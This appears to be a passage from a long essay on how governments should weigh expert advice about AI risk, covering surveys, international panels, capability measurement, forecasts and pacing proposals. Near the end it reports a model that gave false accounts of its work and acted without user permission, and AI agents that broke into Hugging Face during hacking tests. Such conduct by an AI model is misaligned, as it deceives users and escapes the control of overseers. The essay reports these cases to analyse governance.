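A survey can avoid this problem by asking people only about risks they know. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Policy documents counted as contributions. The researchers invited some people directly, asked them to suggest colleagues, and let others volunteer.

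Of the 211 participants who gave a region, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe, while three people were in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in Africa. Of the 227 who described their employer, 45 per cent worked at universities, 24 per cent at other research organisations and 5 per cent in government. Nine people worked for companies building the most advanced models. Fifty-seven per cent claimed expertise in failures of governance, 44 per cent in dangerous capabilities, 31 per cent in cyberattacks and weapons, and 24 per cent in inequality and employment.

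Participants chose which of 24 risks they were expert in, and the published counts imply that they chose more than eight on average. Hardly anyone does original research on eight subjects, so most of the ratings probably came from people who know a field well but are outside its core-set, the scientists who do the research on a disputed question. Collins would expect such people to be more certain than the researchers themselves.

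The experts rated each risk from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that nobody took new precautions. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and cyberattacks and weapons all averaged 3.49. Concentration of power averaged 3.47 and false information 3.44, so the order of the top five means very little. On average the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 per cent or more. When they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, they lowered the figure for dangerous capabilities to about 12 per cent.

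Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into an overall probability of catastrophe, because they did not ask experts about the combined chance and the catastrophes probably overlap. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The researchers' definition of catastrophe is also very broad. It includes both events that kill more than a million people and events that cause financial losses above $100 billion, so two experts who both answered "20 per cent" may have had very different disasters in mind.

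The experts agreed on some matters much more than on others. They also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, and Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. By that standard, the experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They mostly agreed that users and the wider public were the most exposed, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose models bore the most responsibility for acting. After three rounds they still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, the question on which a government would most want their help.

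The 272 experts' agreement about responsibility is weaker evidence than it seems, because Saeri and colleagues asked for a single rating that combined who can act, who ought to, and who causes the harm. A specialist may know that a cloud-computing company could cut off a dangerous customer. But whether the company should be held responsible for what its customers do is a question of how to share blame, and Saeri and colleagues say that further data would not settle it. On that question the experts were giving their opinions as citizens, mostly of rich countries.

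### Working for the company that sells the model

The Delphi panel included only nine people from the leading companies, so it was fairly independent of them but had little inside knowledge of their newest models. On the question of what those models can do, much of the core-set works for the companies that sell them. According to the United Nations panel, private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. Companies also largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. Some methods of checking a model's honesty require access to its internal workings, and outsiders can examine those in a closed model only if the company lets them.

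An engineer who holds shares in an AI company may still understand its model better than anybody else and describe it truthfully. But the government cannot easily tell this engineer from one who has persuaded themselves that a worrying result was a fluke. It is in much the same position as the people who watched the Central Electricity Generating Board crash a train into its own nuclear fuel flask. Excluding company staff would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude most of the people who have seen the evidence.

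A better remedy is to give outsiders enough access to join the core-set. The United Nations panel compares AI unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, for which independent assessment is routine. Outsiders with access would still have interests of their own. A researcher whose grants depend on AI looking dangerous has an incentive too, though usually a smaller one than a shareholder's. Opposed interests do not cancel out, but they are useful when each side can point to evidence the other can check, as Greenpeace's experts did with the missing rails. Outsiders who have never been allowed to examine the model cannot offer such evidence.

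### People who work with deployed systems

The Cumbrian farmers' counterparts in AI may be the workers who label training data, the moderators who remove harmful content, and the clinicians and teachers who use finished products. A radiologist who uses a program to read scans learns from many cases, as the farmers did, because later tests show which tumours the program missed. Someone who rates thousands of a model's answers can learn where the company's instructions make no sense, and a moderator can learn how people reword a forbidden request. Teachers see many pupils but seldom find out what the same pupils would have learned without a chatbot. None of these people learns from the job whether a future model will deceive its developers.

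*AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief by Oduro and Kneese for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example of what experience can contribute. Researchers at the University of Washington spent several months recording and reflecting on their own use of generative AI to find out how accessible it was. They noticed subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results. A test that scores answers as right or wrong could easily miss this prejudice, because somebody has to recognise it. But these researchers were academics using a recognised method, so the case is better evidence for the value of experience than for the value of people without credentials.

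Experience also helps people judge whether a system works in a particular place. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. It says this saved thousands from preventable blindness because an existing care network made sure they received treatment. A developer can measure how accurately the program reads an image of an eye, but a nurse at a rural clinic is more likely to know whether the patient will reach a surgeon.

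### Two panels that state the consensus

Governments already have two international bodies that do some of what Collins and Evans wanted from the Owls. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* how they wrote it, and the United Nations' *FAQ* explains how the UN panel works.

| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | United Nations scientific panel |
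|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Who takes part | The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, and more than 30 writers, with an advisory panel | 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Who chose them | Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the advisers | The Secretary-General chose from over 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them |
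| Role of AI companies | They review drafts | Some of their staff are members |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta among the UN panel's members. All members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates before the appointments, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

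Diplomats still made the final decision, appointing the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because Russia's nominee helped to manage a state-owned bank. Jasanoff might welcome a procedure that makes governments defend their choice of experts in public, but it also lets them object to an expert for reasons that have little to do with expertise. The United States is also missing from the published list of countries that nominated advisers to Bengio's report, although American institutions produced more than half of the notable models of 2025.

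Agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers on his report. At least six of the report's writers also contributed to the Delphi study. A third document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), came out of a conference that included researchers from AI developers. It draws on Bengio's report, and he sits on its steering committee. Such overlap is normal when few people work on a subject, but a minister who finds the same conclusion in all four places does not have four independent sources for it.

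Both bodies say that they inform policy without recommending it. The UN panel does not fully keep to this. After observing that AI serves only a small part of the world's languages and cultures, it writes that "proactive investment is needed". Bengio and colleagues are stricter about not giving advice, but they narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced systems. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. A minister who read only the 2026 edition would learn a good deal about loss of control and very little about biased hiring programs, and could infer an order of priorities that nobody had recommended.

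### Should the membership be wider?

Oduro and Kneese want governments to hire social scientists and humanities scholars without also requiring them to have technical training. Their best example is an analysis of two crashes during public tests of self-driving vehicles. Both vehicles had suitable safety features, but the human operators used them rarely or hesitantly. An engineer who examined only the vehicle could have missed the cause. By Collins and Evans's own rule, people who study how operators behave belong in the core-set for such a crash, because their work bears directly on why it happened.

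Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger made a broader case in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written in 2023 when the British government was recruiting technical experts ahead of its AI summit. They pointed to pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. During the Covid pandemic, these often failed to detect dangerously low levels in people with darker skin, because the designers had not made sure the readings were accurate for everyone. This is a good argument for consulting other specialists, such as doctors who can compare the readings with blood samples.

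Vallor and Luger also ask which technical experts can judge what makes a harm "significant", or whose values an AI system should follow. No technical expert can decide these things on everyone else's behalf, and neither can a professor of ethics. Philosophers can show what a choice commits people to, which is useful on a committee, but this gives them no more right than a programmer to make the choice. The two questions support a larger role for citizens in the political phase, but do little to show that a scientific panel needs different professors.

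In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose widening participation much further. They list seven kinds of expertise, including those of elected representatives, industry and affected communities, and would let stakeholder groups veto high-risk uses of AI. Some members of an affected community know things that no audit would find. But people can be affected without having relevant expertise, like the London financiers who bought the sheep farms and knew nothing about sheep. Multiple vetoes could also block most proposals. If seven groups each independently approved nine proposals in ten, fewer than half would pass.

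Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that it is unclear how to identify a community's representatives or make them legitimate. Until that is settled, seats on a panel will tend to go to people who are already organised, as they did among the AIDS activists. A panel could avoid some of this by asking which question each new member's work or experience bears on. A nurse who has used a diagnostic program for two years would have relevant experience when the panel discusses that program, but not when it discusses whether a model could help someone make a virus.

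## How far specialists can settle different AI questions

A government that knows whom to ask about an AI risk must still judge how complete an answer to expect. Collins and Evans thought this depended on the kind of science involved, and near the end of their 2002 paper they sorted science into four types.

### Four types of science

In normal science, specialists have no major disputes and the matter is as settled as it can be. Officials can treat scientists as consultants unless a court case or a wider controversy reopens the question. Golem science, named after the strong, clumsy clay creature of Jewish legend, is still in dispute, but further specialist work could settle it. In 2002, examples included whether certain genetically modified potatoes damage rats' stomachs and how strong the link was between BSE and the human disease. Collins and Evans saw no reason for anyone outside the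 laboratories and medical schools to influence those answers. They gave the public more say over what to do in the meantime, and expected the balance to shift back towards specialists as agreement formed, perhaps over decades.

Historical science deals with unique developments that nobody can repeat in a laboratory, such as the effect of genetically modified crops on a whole ecosystem. Collins and Evans expected no agreement on such questions in the foreseeable future, because the systems are too complicated to model accurately and may be chaotic. The public therefore keeps its larger say, and the institutions that bring experts and citizens together must be lasting ones.

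Reflexive historical science is the study of unique, complex developments whose outcome depends partly on what people decide to do. Collins and Evans's example is global warming, where the results of political and ethical debates are among the inputs. This gives people who study politics, regulation and society a place in the technical phase, which includes judging, for example, whether a carbon tax would survive the next election. Citizens also have a role beyond voting, because an emissions policy works only if much of the public goes along with it.

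Climate change also shows that the types fit questions better than whole subjects. Collins and Evans expected no early agreement on global warming, but Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, could already cite a robust consensus that human activity was changing the climate. The temperature in 2100 is still an open question because it depends on future emissions. The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is that every thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. If emissions stay near 40 billion tonnes a year until 2100, they will add about 1.3°C. If they fall steadily to zero by 2050, they will add about 0.2°C. Physicists can calculate both figures, but they cannot use physics to predict which path people will take.

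People have political reasons to misclassify questions. Demeritt describes a leaked Republican strategy document that advised candidates to "challenge the science", because voters who came to think the science was settled would change their views on global warming. A politician who wants to delay action gains by presenting a settled question as open. A company that wants to release a product has the opposite incentive, to present an open question as settled.

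### Sorting the questions about AI

| Question | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a published attack break today's encryption standards? | Normal | Trained people can check the proof and calculate the cost |
| Will somebody find an attack that does? | Golem | Further research could produce one |
| How long a task can current models complete? | Golem | Researchers can run more tests and argue out their methods |
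| Does a particular model pursue goals nobody intended? | Golem | Researchers can repeat the experiments, though they dispute what the results mean |
| How has AI changed the hiring of junior programmers since 2023? | Historical | It happened once, alongside other changes in the economy |
| Will developers cut safety testing to keep up with rivals? | Reflexive historical | Companies and governments can still decide otherwise |
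| How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2050? | Reflexive historical | The answer combines open technical questions with choices nobody has made yet |

Some of these placements are debatable. The question about an AI model's goals is not historical, even though each model is unique, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times under the same conditions, which no climatologist can do with the Earth. The question about hiring is historical without being reflexive because no later decision can change what has already happened. Few AI questions are like this, since most are about the future. Economists and historians can inform the question about safety testing, though it may look political rather than scientific. They have studied how companies in other industries behaved under competition and know more about this than most voters do.

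### An attack on encryption

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a grid with many dimensions, which is easy to navigate with the key and very hard without it. Two of the quantum-resistant standards from NIST, the American standards agency, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use grids with extra algebraic structure. This structure makes them efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a way to exploit it that one of its models had found.

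The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published a judgement the same day. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), CIRG is a new panel of 21 experts, several of whom had had the results for two weeks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and runs in "quasi-polynomial" time. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the number of steps is *n* raised to a power that grows only as fast as the logarithm of *n*.

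As a simplification, suppose the attack takes a number of steps equal to *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would then raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, compared with a rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² for an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps. Making the components larger therefore adds much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

The real attack needs far more computation than the simplified one. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions of the two standards. (The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.) Older attacks need far less computation and are still far from practical. The new attack also gains most as *n* grows, but the standards reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping *n* at 256. Three days later, NIST (2026) announced that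 it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards.

A public vote could not improve on cryptographers' judgement of whether ML-KEM is secure. Everyone who banks online has a stake in encryption, but the number of steps needed to break ML-KEM would be the same even if 90 per cent of them declared it broken, and it does not depend on NIST's confidence either. The cryptographers' judgement is worth having because others in the field can check the security proof and the estimate of how many steps an attack would take, and a computer has already checked the proof.

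The same kind of specialist reaches the opposite verdict when the mathematics supports it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate digital signature standard. HAWK's designers had good reason to defend it, but they withdrew it about 17 hours after the public announcement, having had the attack since June, according to Qtonic Quantum's newsletter. HAWK had already survived two rounds of expert review, which is a reason for caution about ML-KEM too. CIRG expects researchers to improve the new lattice attack soon and does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic has become less confident in structured lattices over the long term. Specialists have therefore settled what this attack can do, but they don't yet know how much stronger later attacks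 will be.

Specialists can settle a question only if they can see the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that officials said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government will not say which systems are affected. Outside cryptographers cannot check the officials' reassurance in the way that CIRG checked Anthropic's lattice results. They could help to estimate whether publication would benefit attackers more than defenders, but who should have the power to keep such a secret is a political question.

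### What models can do

The non-profit METR tries to measure AI models' abilities in units people can understand. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve passes 50 per cent. A model that completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of five-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 25-hour tasks has a time horizon of five hours. This does not mean that the model works for five hours or can be relied on for a five-hour job.

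In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The full title also says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

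METR keeps running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at nearly every task in the set, so few tasks were left that could show its limits. Long tasks are also expensive to time, and for many of them METR had guessed how long a person would take.

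Adding new tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The first figure implies that time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and the second about seventeenfold. METR thought the new set was better, but acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks and was now measuring something slightly different.

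Statisticians have also questioned measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AIs as tasks taking half an hour. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so time horizons can double at a steady rate while AIs' ability improves unevenly.

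The largest disagreement is about whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate were 33 times as long as the figure for AI's performance inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for Google. Naam had extrapolated the horizons from another index, which may account for part of the gap. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR found a similar weakness when its staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

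These results are compatible, because a model can finish a well-defined programming task that would take a person three days and still be poor at deciding which task is worth doing. Much of the dispute is about which of these abilities "what models can do" refers to. It resembles the dispute over Weber's detectors, in which physicists disagreed about what a good instrument would register. The question belongs to Golem science because specialists can make progress on it by reporting the abilities separately, timing more people on long tasks and testing whether scores predict performance at work.

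But closure is less certain here than in Collins and Evans's examples, because the models keep changing. Physicists argued about gravitational waves for more than forty years, and the waves stayed the same throughout. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor. Researchers may reach firm agreement about a model that nobody uses any more, while the minister is asking about one that came out last week.

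Companies can also keep the question open by withholding evidence. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's main finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other specialists might well have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

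### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of the danger from AI vary enormously. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a figure of 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with much lower ones from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute describes Amodei's figure as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, but his own words in 2025 were vaguer. He said that things might go "really, really badly". The panel's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The 21.5 per cent that Saeri and colleagues' Delphi experts gave for dangerous capabilities alone by 2030 is about 70 times the panel's figure for AI as a whole, though the Delphi study's very broad definition of catastrophe probably explains part of the gap.

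One way to choose between such estimates is to check whose earlier forecasts came true. In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist at 3 per cent. Nobody can score those answers yet, but the answers to some of the tournament's other questions are now known. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares newer forecasts, including some that Todd made as a member of the expert panel, with what happened.

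| What people were forecasting | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters) and 8.6% (specialists), made in 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
| An AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |
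| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
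| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Every error in the table is in the same direction. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months' time tended to arrive in six to 18. They were not the least accurate group despite their financial interest in exciting forecasts, but they also had inside knowledge and some control over the outcome. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

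This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who thinks the danger is low because they expect slow progress. It gives much less support to any particular estimate of the danger, because a person can be right about how fast models improve and wrong about whether people will keep them under control. In the tournament's early results, the institute found no clear relation between how accurately people answered short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

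Waiting will not help much either. Suppose one group puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 2 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, the evidence will favour the first group by only 1.2 to 1, because it gave that outcome a probability of 98 per cent and the second group gave it 80. That is hardly enough to change anyone's mind. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence will favour the second group by 10 to 1, but it will come too late to be of use.

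Even a forecaster with a perfect record couldn't settle the part of the question that depends on decisions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if governments require independent testing of models and 10 per cent if they don't. A forecaster who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely will report 6 per cent. If a minister reads this forecast and passes the law, the chance falls to 2 per cent, even though the forecaster made no mistake. Mowshowitz writes, "We could stop the labs," although he expects fast AI development to go very badly.

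Specialists can therefore help more by estimating what would follow from each choice than by giving a single number. The Delphi experts did this when they gave separate estimates for a world with practical precautions. This work needs social scientists, because somebody has to judge whether companies would obey a testing law or move elsewhere. But conditional estimates are hard to check. If the government passes the law, nobody will find out what would have happened without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to conditional ones.

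### Open does not mean anyone's guess

Even if specialists cannot settle the most serious question about AI, the chance of catastrophe, they may still understand it much better than a newspaper columnist does, so the columnist's estimate is not necessarily as good as theirs. Similarly, nobody knows who will win next year's football league, but someone who has watched every match will usually make a better guess than someone who has watched none.

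Specialists have the clearest advantage when a large question breaks down into smaller ones. Whether a novice could use a model to start an epidemic depends on whether the model gives correct help, whether the novice can do the laboratory work and whether other safeguards fail. If the chances at each step were 50, 10 and 20 per cent, the overall chance would be 1 per cent. If a biologist showed that 99 novices in 100 would fail at the laboratory work, rather than 90, the overall chance would fall to 0.1 per cent. That would not settle the question, because the other two figures would still be uncertain and a new law could change either of them.

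Collins and Evans argue for giving the public more weight in deciding what to do while specialists disagree, not in estimating what will happen. The forecasting record supports this distinction. Specialists underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the public underestimated it more, so a government that averaged the two groups' forecasts would have been less accurate than one that used the specialists' forecasts alone.

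## Choices about framing and acceptable risk inside technical AI work

Even if specialists could tell a government exactly how likely a new AI model was to cause a disaster, the government would still have to decide what counts as a disaster and what probability of one is acceptable. Collins and Evans would leave the estimate to people with expertise and those decisions to the political phase. Wynne would expect such decisions to keep coming up during the specialists' work. Four disputes about AI test the two views: what standard a model must meet before release, what measure companies might use to limit progress, what to call different risks, and who has to prove what before development continues.

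### A model that fell short of its maker's standard

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It would also press on with a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help.

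Specialists can measure how often a model does these things, but what rate is acceptable isn't a technical question. Suppose a model gives a false account of its work once in every 1,000 tasks, and its successor does so twice. Statisticians can work out how many tests it takes to be sure of the difference. If people give the model 100 million tasks a day, the successor will produce 100,000 more false reports a day, and specialists could estimate the damage. Somebody then has to weigh that damage against the extra work the new model completes. OpenAI made this judgement for GPT-6.1 Astra and decided not to release it.

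A company or a regulator can make this choice openly before anyone runs a test. People who have never trained a model can argue about a rule such as "no more than one false report in 1,000 tasks". A rule of "no worse than the last model" would be harder to argue about, because nobody may have decided that the last model was honest enough. The European Food Safety Authority's comparison of genetically modified maize with intensive farming has the same weakness.

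Even when the limit is clear, the people who grade the tests have to decide what counts as a false report. A model may say that it checked a calculation when it didn't, or it may simply not mention that it skipped the check. If it makes the false claim in 5 tasks out of 1,000 and leaves out the skipped check in another 30, its rate of false reports is 0.5 per cent if only the claims count and 3.5 per cent if the omissions count too. It can be similarly unclear what a user has permitted. A user who asks a model to book a flight has presumably agreed to let it open the airline's website, but perhaps not to let it pay extra for a better seat. Whoever writes the test has to decide such cases, and so sets part of the standard.

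OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability also leaves much to the testers' judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that an earlier Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if, when properly equipped, it can find new weaknesses in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Testers must decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well protected. OpenAI also chose to require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the level, when it could have decided never to release such a model.

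OpenAI had written the threshold into its safety rules in advance, which is what Collins and Evans would want. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting those rules in August 2026, after the model had come close to the threshold. It may have had good reasons, since it had just learned a lot about what its models could do. But a standard does little to bind a company that can revise it whenever a model approaches it. The company's new monitoring also has an overhead of about 20 per cent in computing power, so somebody had to decide how much computing power to use for safety.

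The breach in Constantin's title also raises the question of what a standard is for. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. No release standard could have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an earlier check, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good results. Specialists can say what such documentation should contain, but knowing how models work does not settle whether the public needs protection from a company's experiments as well as its products.

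### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

Before reinforcement learning, developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Perplexity measures how well the model does this, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. In general, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the "loss", which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next piece.

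In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his own company's figures. He welcomed the idea of shared measures, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

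The omission is large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it is, especially if companies under a limit focus entirely on other methods.

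Another technical problem is that companies split text into pieces differently, so their perplexity scores can't be compared directly. If one company treats each word as one piece and another splits each word in two, a perplexity of 16 for the first is equivalent to 4 for the second, because two guesses at one in four have the same combined odds as one guess at one in sixteen. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could compare companies fairly easily by testing them all on a shared set of texts.

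Whether a technical fact counts against the proposal often depends on what the limit is for. Pachocki had himself warned that perplexity is detached from the tests people act on, such as those for a particular dangerous ability. This hardly worries Larsen and colleagues, because they want to slow AI progress now for several reasons, including poor security and inadequate methods of control. Someone who was content with fast progress and only wanted to stop models from helping to make a virus would find perplexity nearly useless, even if they agreed with Larsen and colleagues on every fact about it. Nobody in this dispute is a layperson, so Wynne's point about framing also applies to disagreements between specialists.

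Most of the objections to a perplexity limit contain both a question for specialists and a choice:

| Objection | What specialists can find out | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Models also improve after pretraining | How much they improve at the same perplexity | Whether to limit one stage of training or a model's overall ability |
| Companies would rely more on reinforcement learning | Whether this makes models harder to control | How much of that danger to accept in return for slower pretraining |
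| Unused discoveries would build up | How fast a company could catch up if the limit ended | Whether extra time now is worth faster progress later |
| Companies could game the measure | What a company did to its data and training methods | Which changes break the rule |
| Pachocki names nobody to enforce it | Who has the skill to inspect a company's training | Who should have the power to rule against a company |

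The choice is hardest to separate from the measurement when a company might game the metric. Larsen and colleagues observe that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity because it would assign zero probability to a letter that occurs in texts. A milder trick would be harder to detect. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 8 and assign a probability of one in a hundred to a symbol that makes up one in a hundred pieces of text. If the company lowered that probability to one in a trillion, the loss would rise by about 0.23 and the perplexity to about 10, although the model would otherwise be almost as capable as before.

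An auditor who could read the company's code and data would probably catch both tricks. But Larsen and colleagues also consider a company that trains a model to predict several pieces at once, or to fill in missing ones. That might be honest research that happens to spoil the measure. The auditor can find out what the company did and what effect it had, but can't say whether the company broke the rule without knowing whether the rule was meant to limit prediction or ability in general.

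Choosing a different measure would not remove such problems. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of its computing power that each company uses to make models more capable, with independent auditors checking that share. In their illustration, a company cuts it from 64 per cent to 19. The share is a simple number, and citizens could debate how high it should be. But an experiment that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it more useful to customers, and the auditors would have to decide whether to count it towards the limit.

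### How to classify a harm

The break-in at Hugging Face could go under more than one of the usual headings. People who call it an accident will ask how the agents got out of their test environment, and will want engineers to build a better one. People who call it misalignment will ask why training produced agents that would do such a thing, and will want researchers to change the training. If they call it structural, they will ask whether OpenAI was testing too hastily because its rivals were close behind, and will look to governments for a remedy. These explanations may all be true. (Misuse fits least well, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.)

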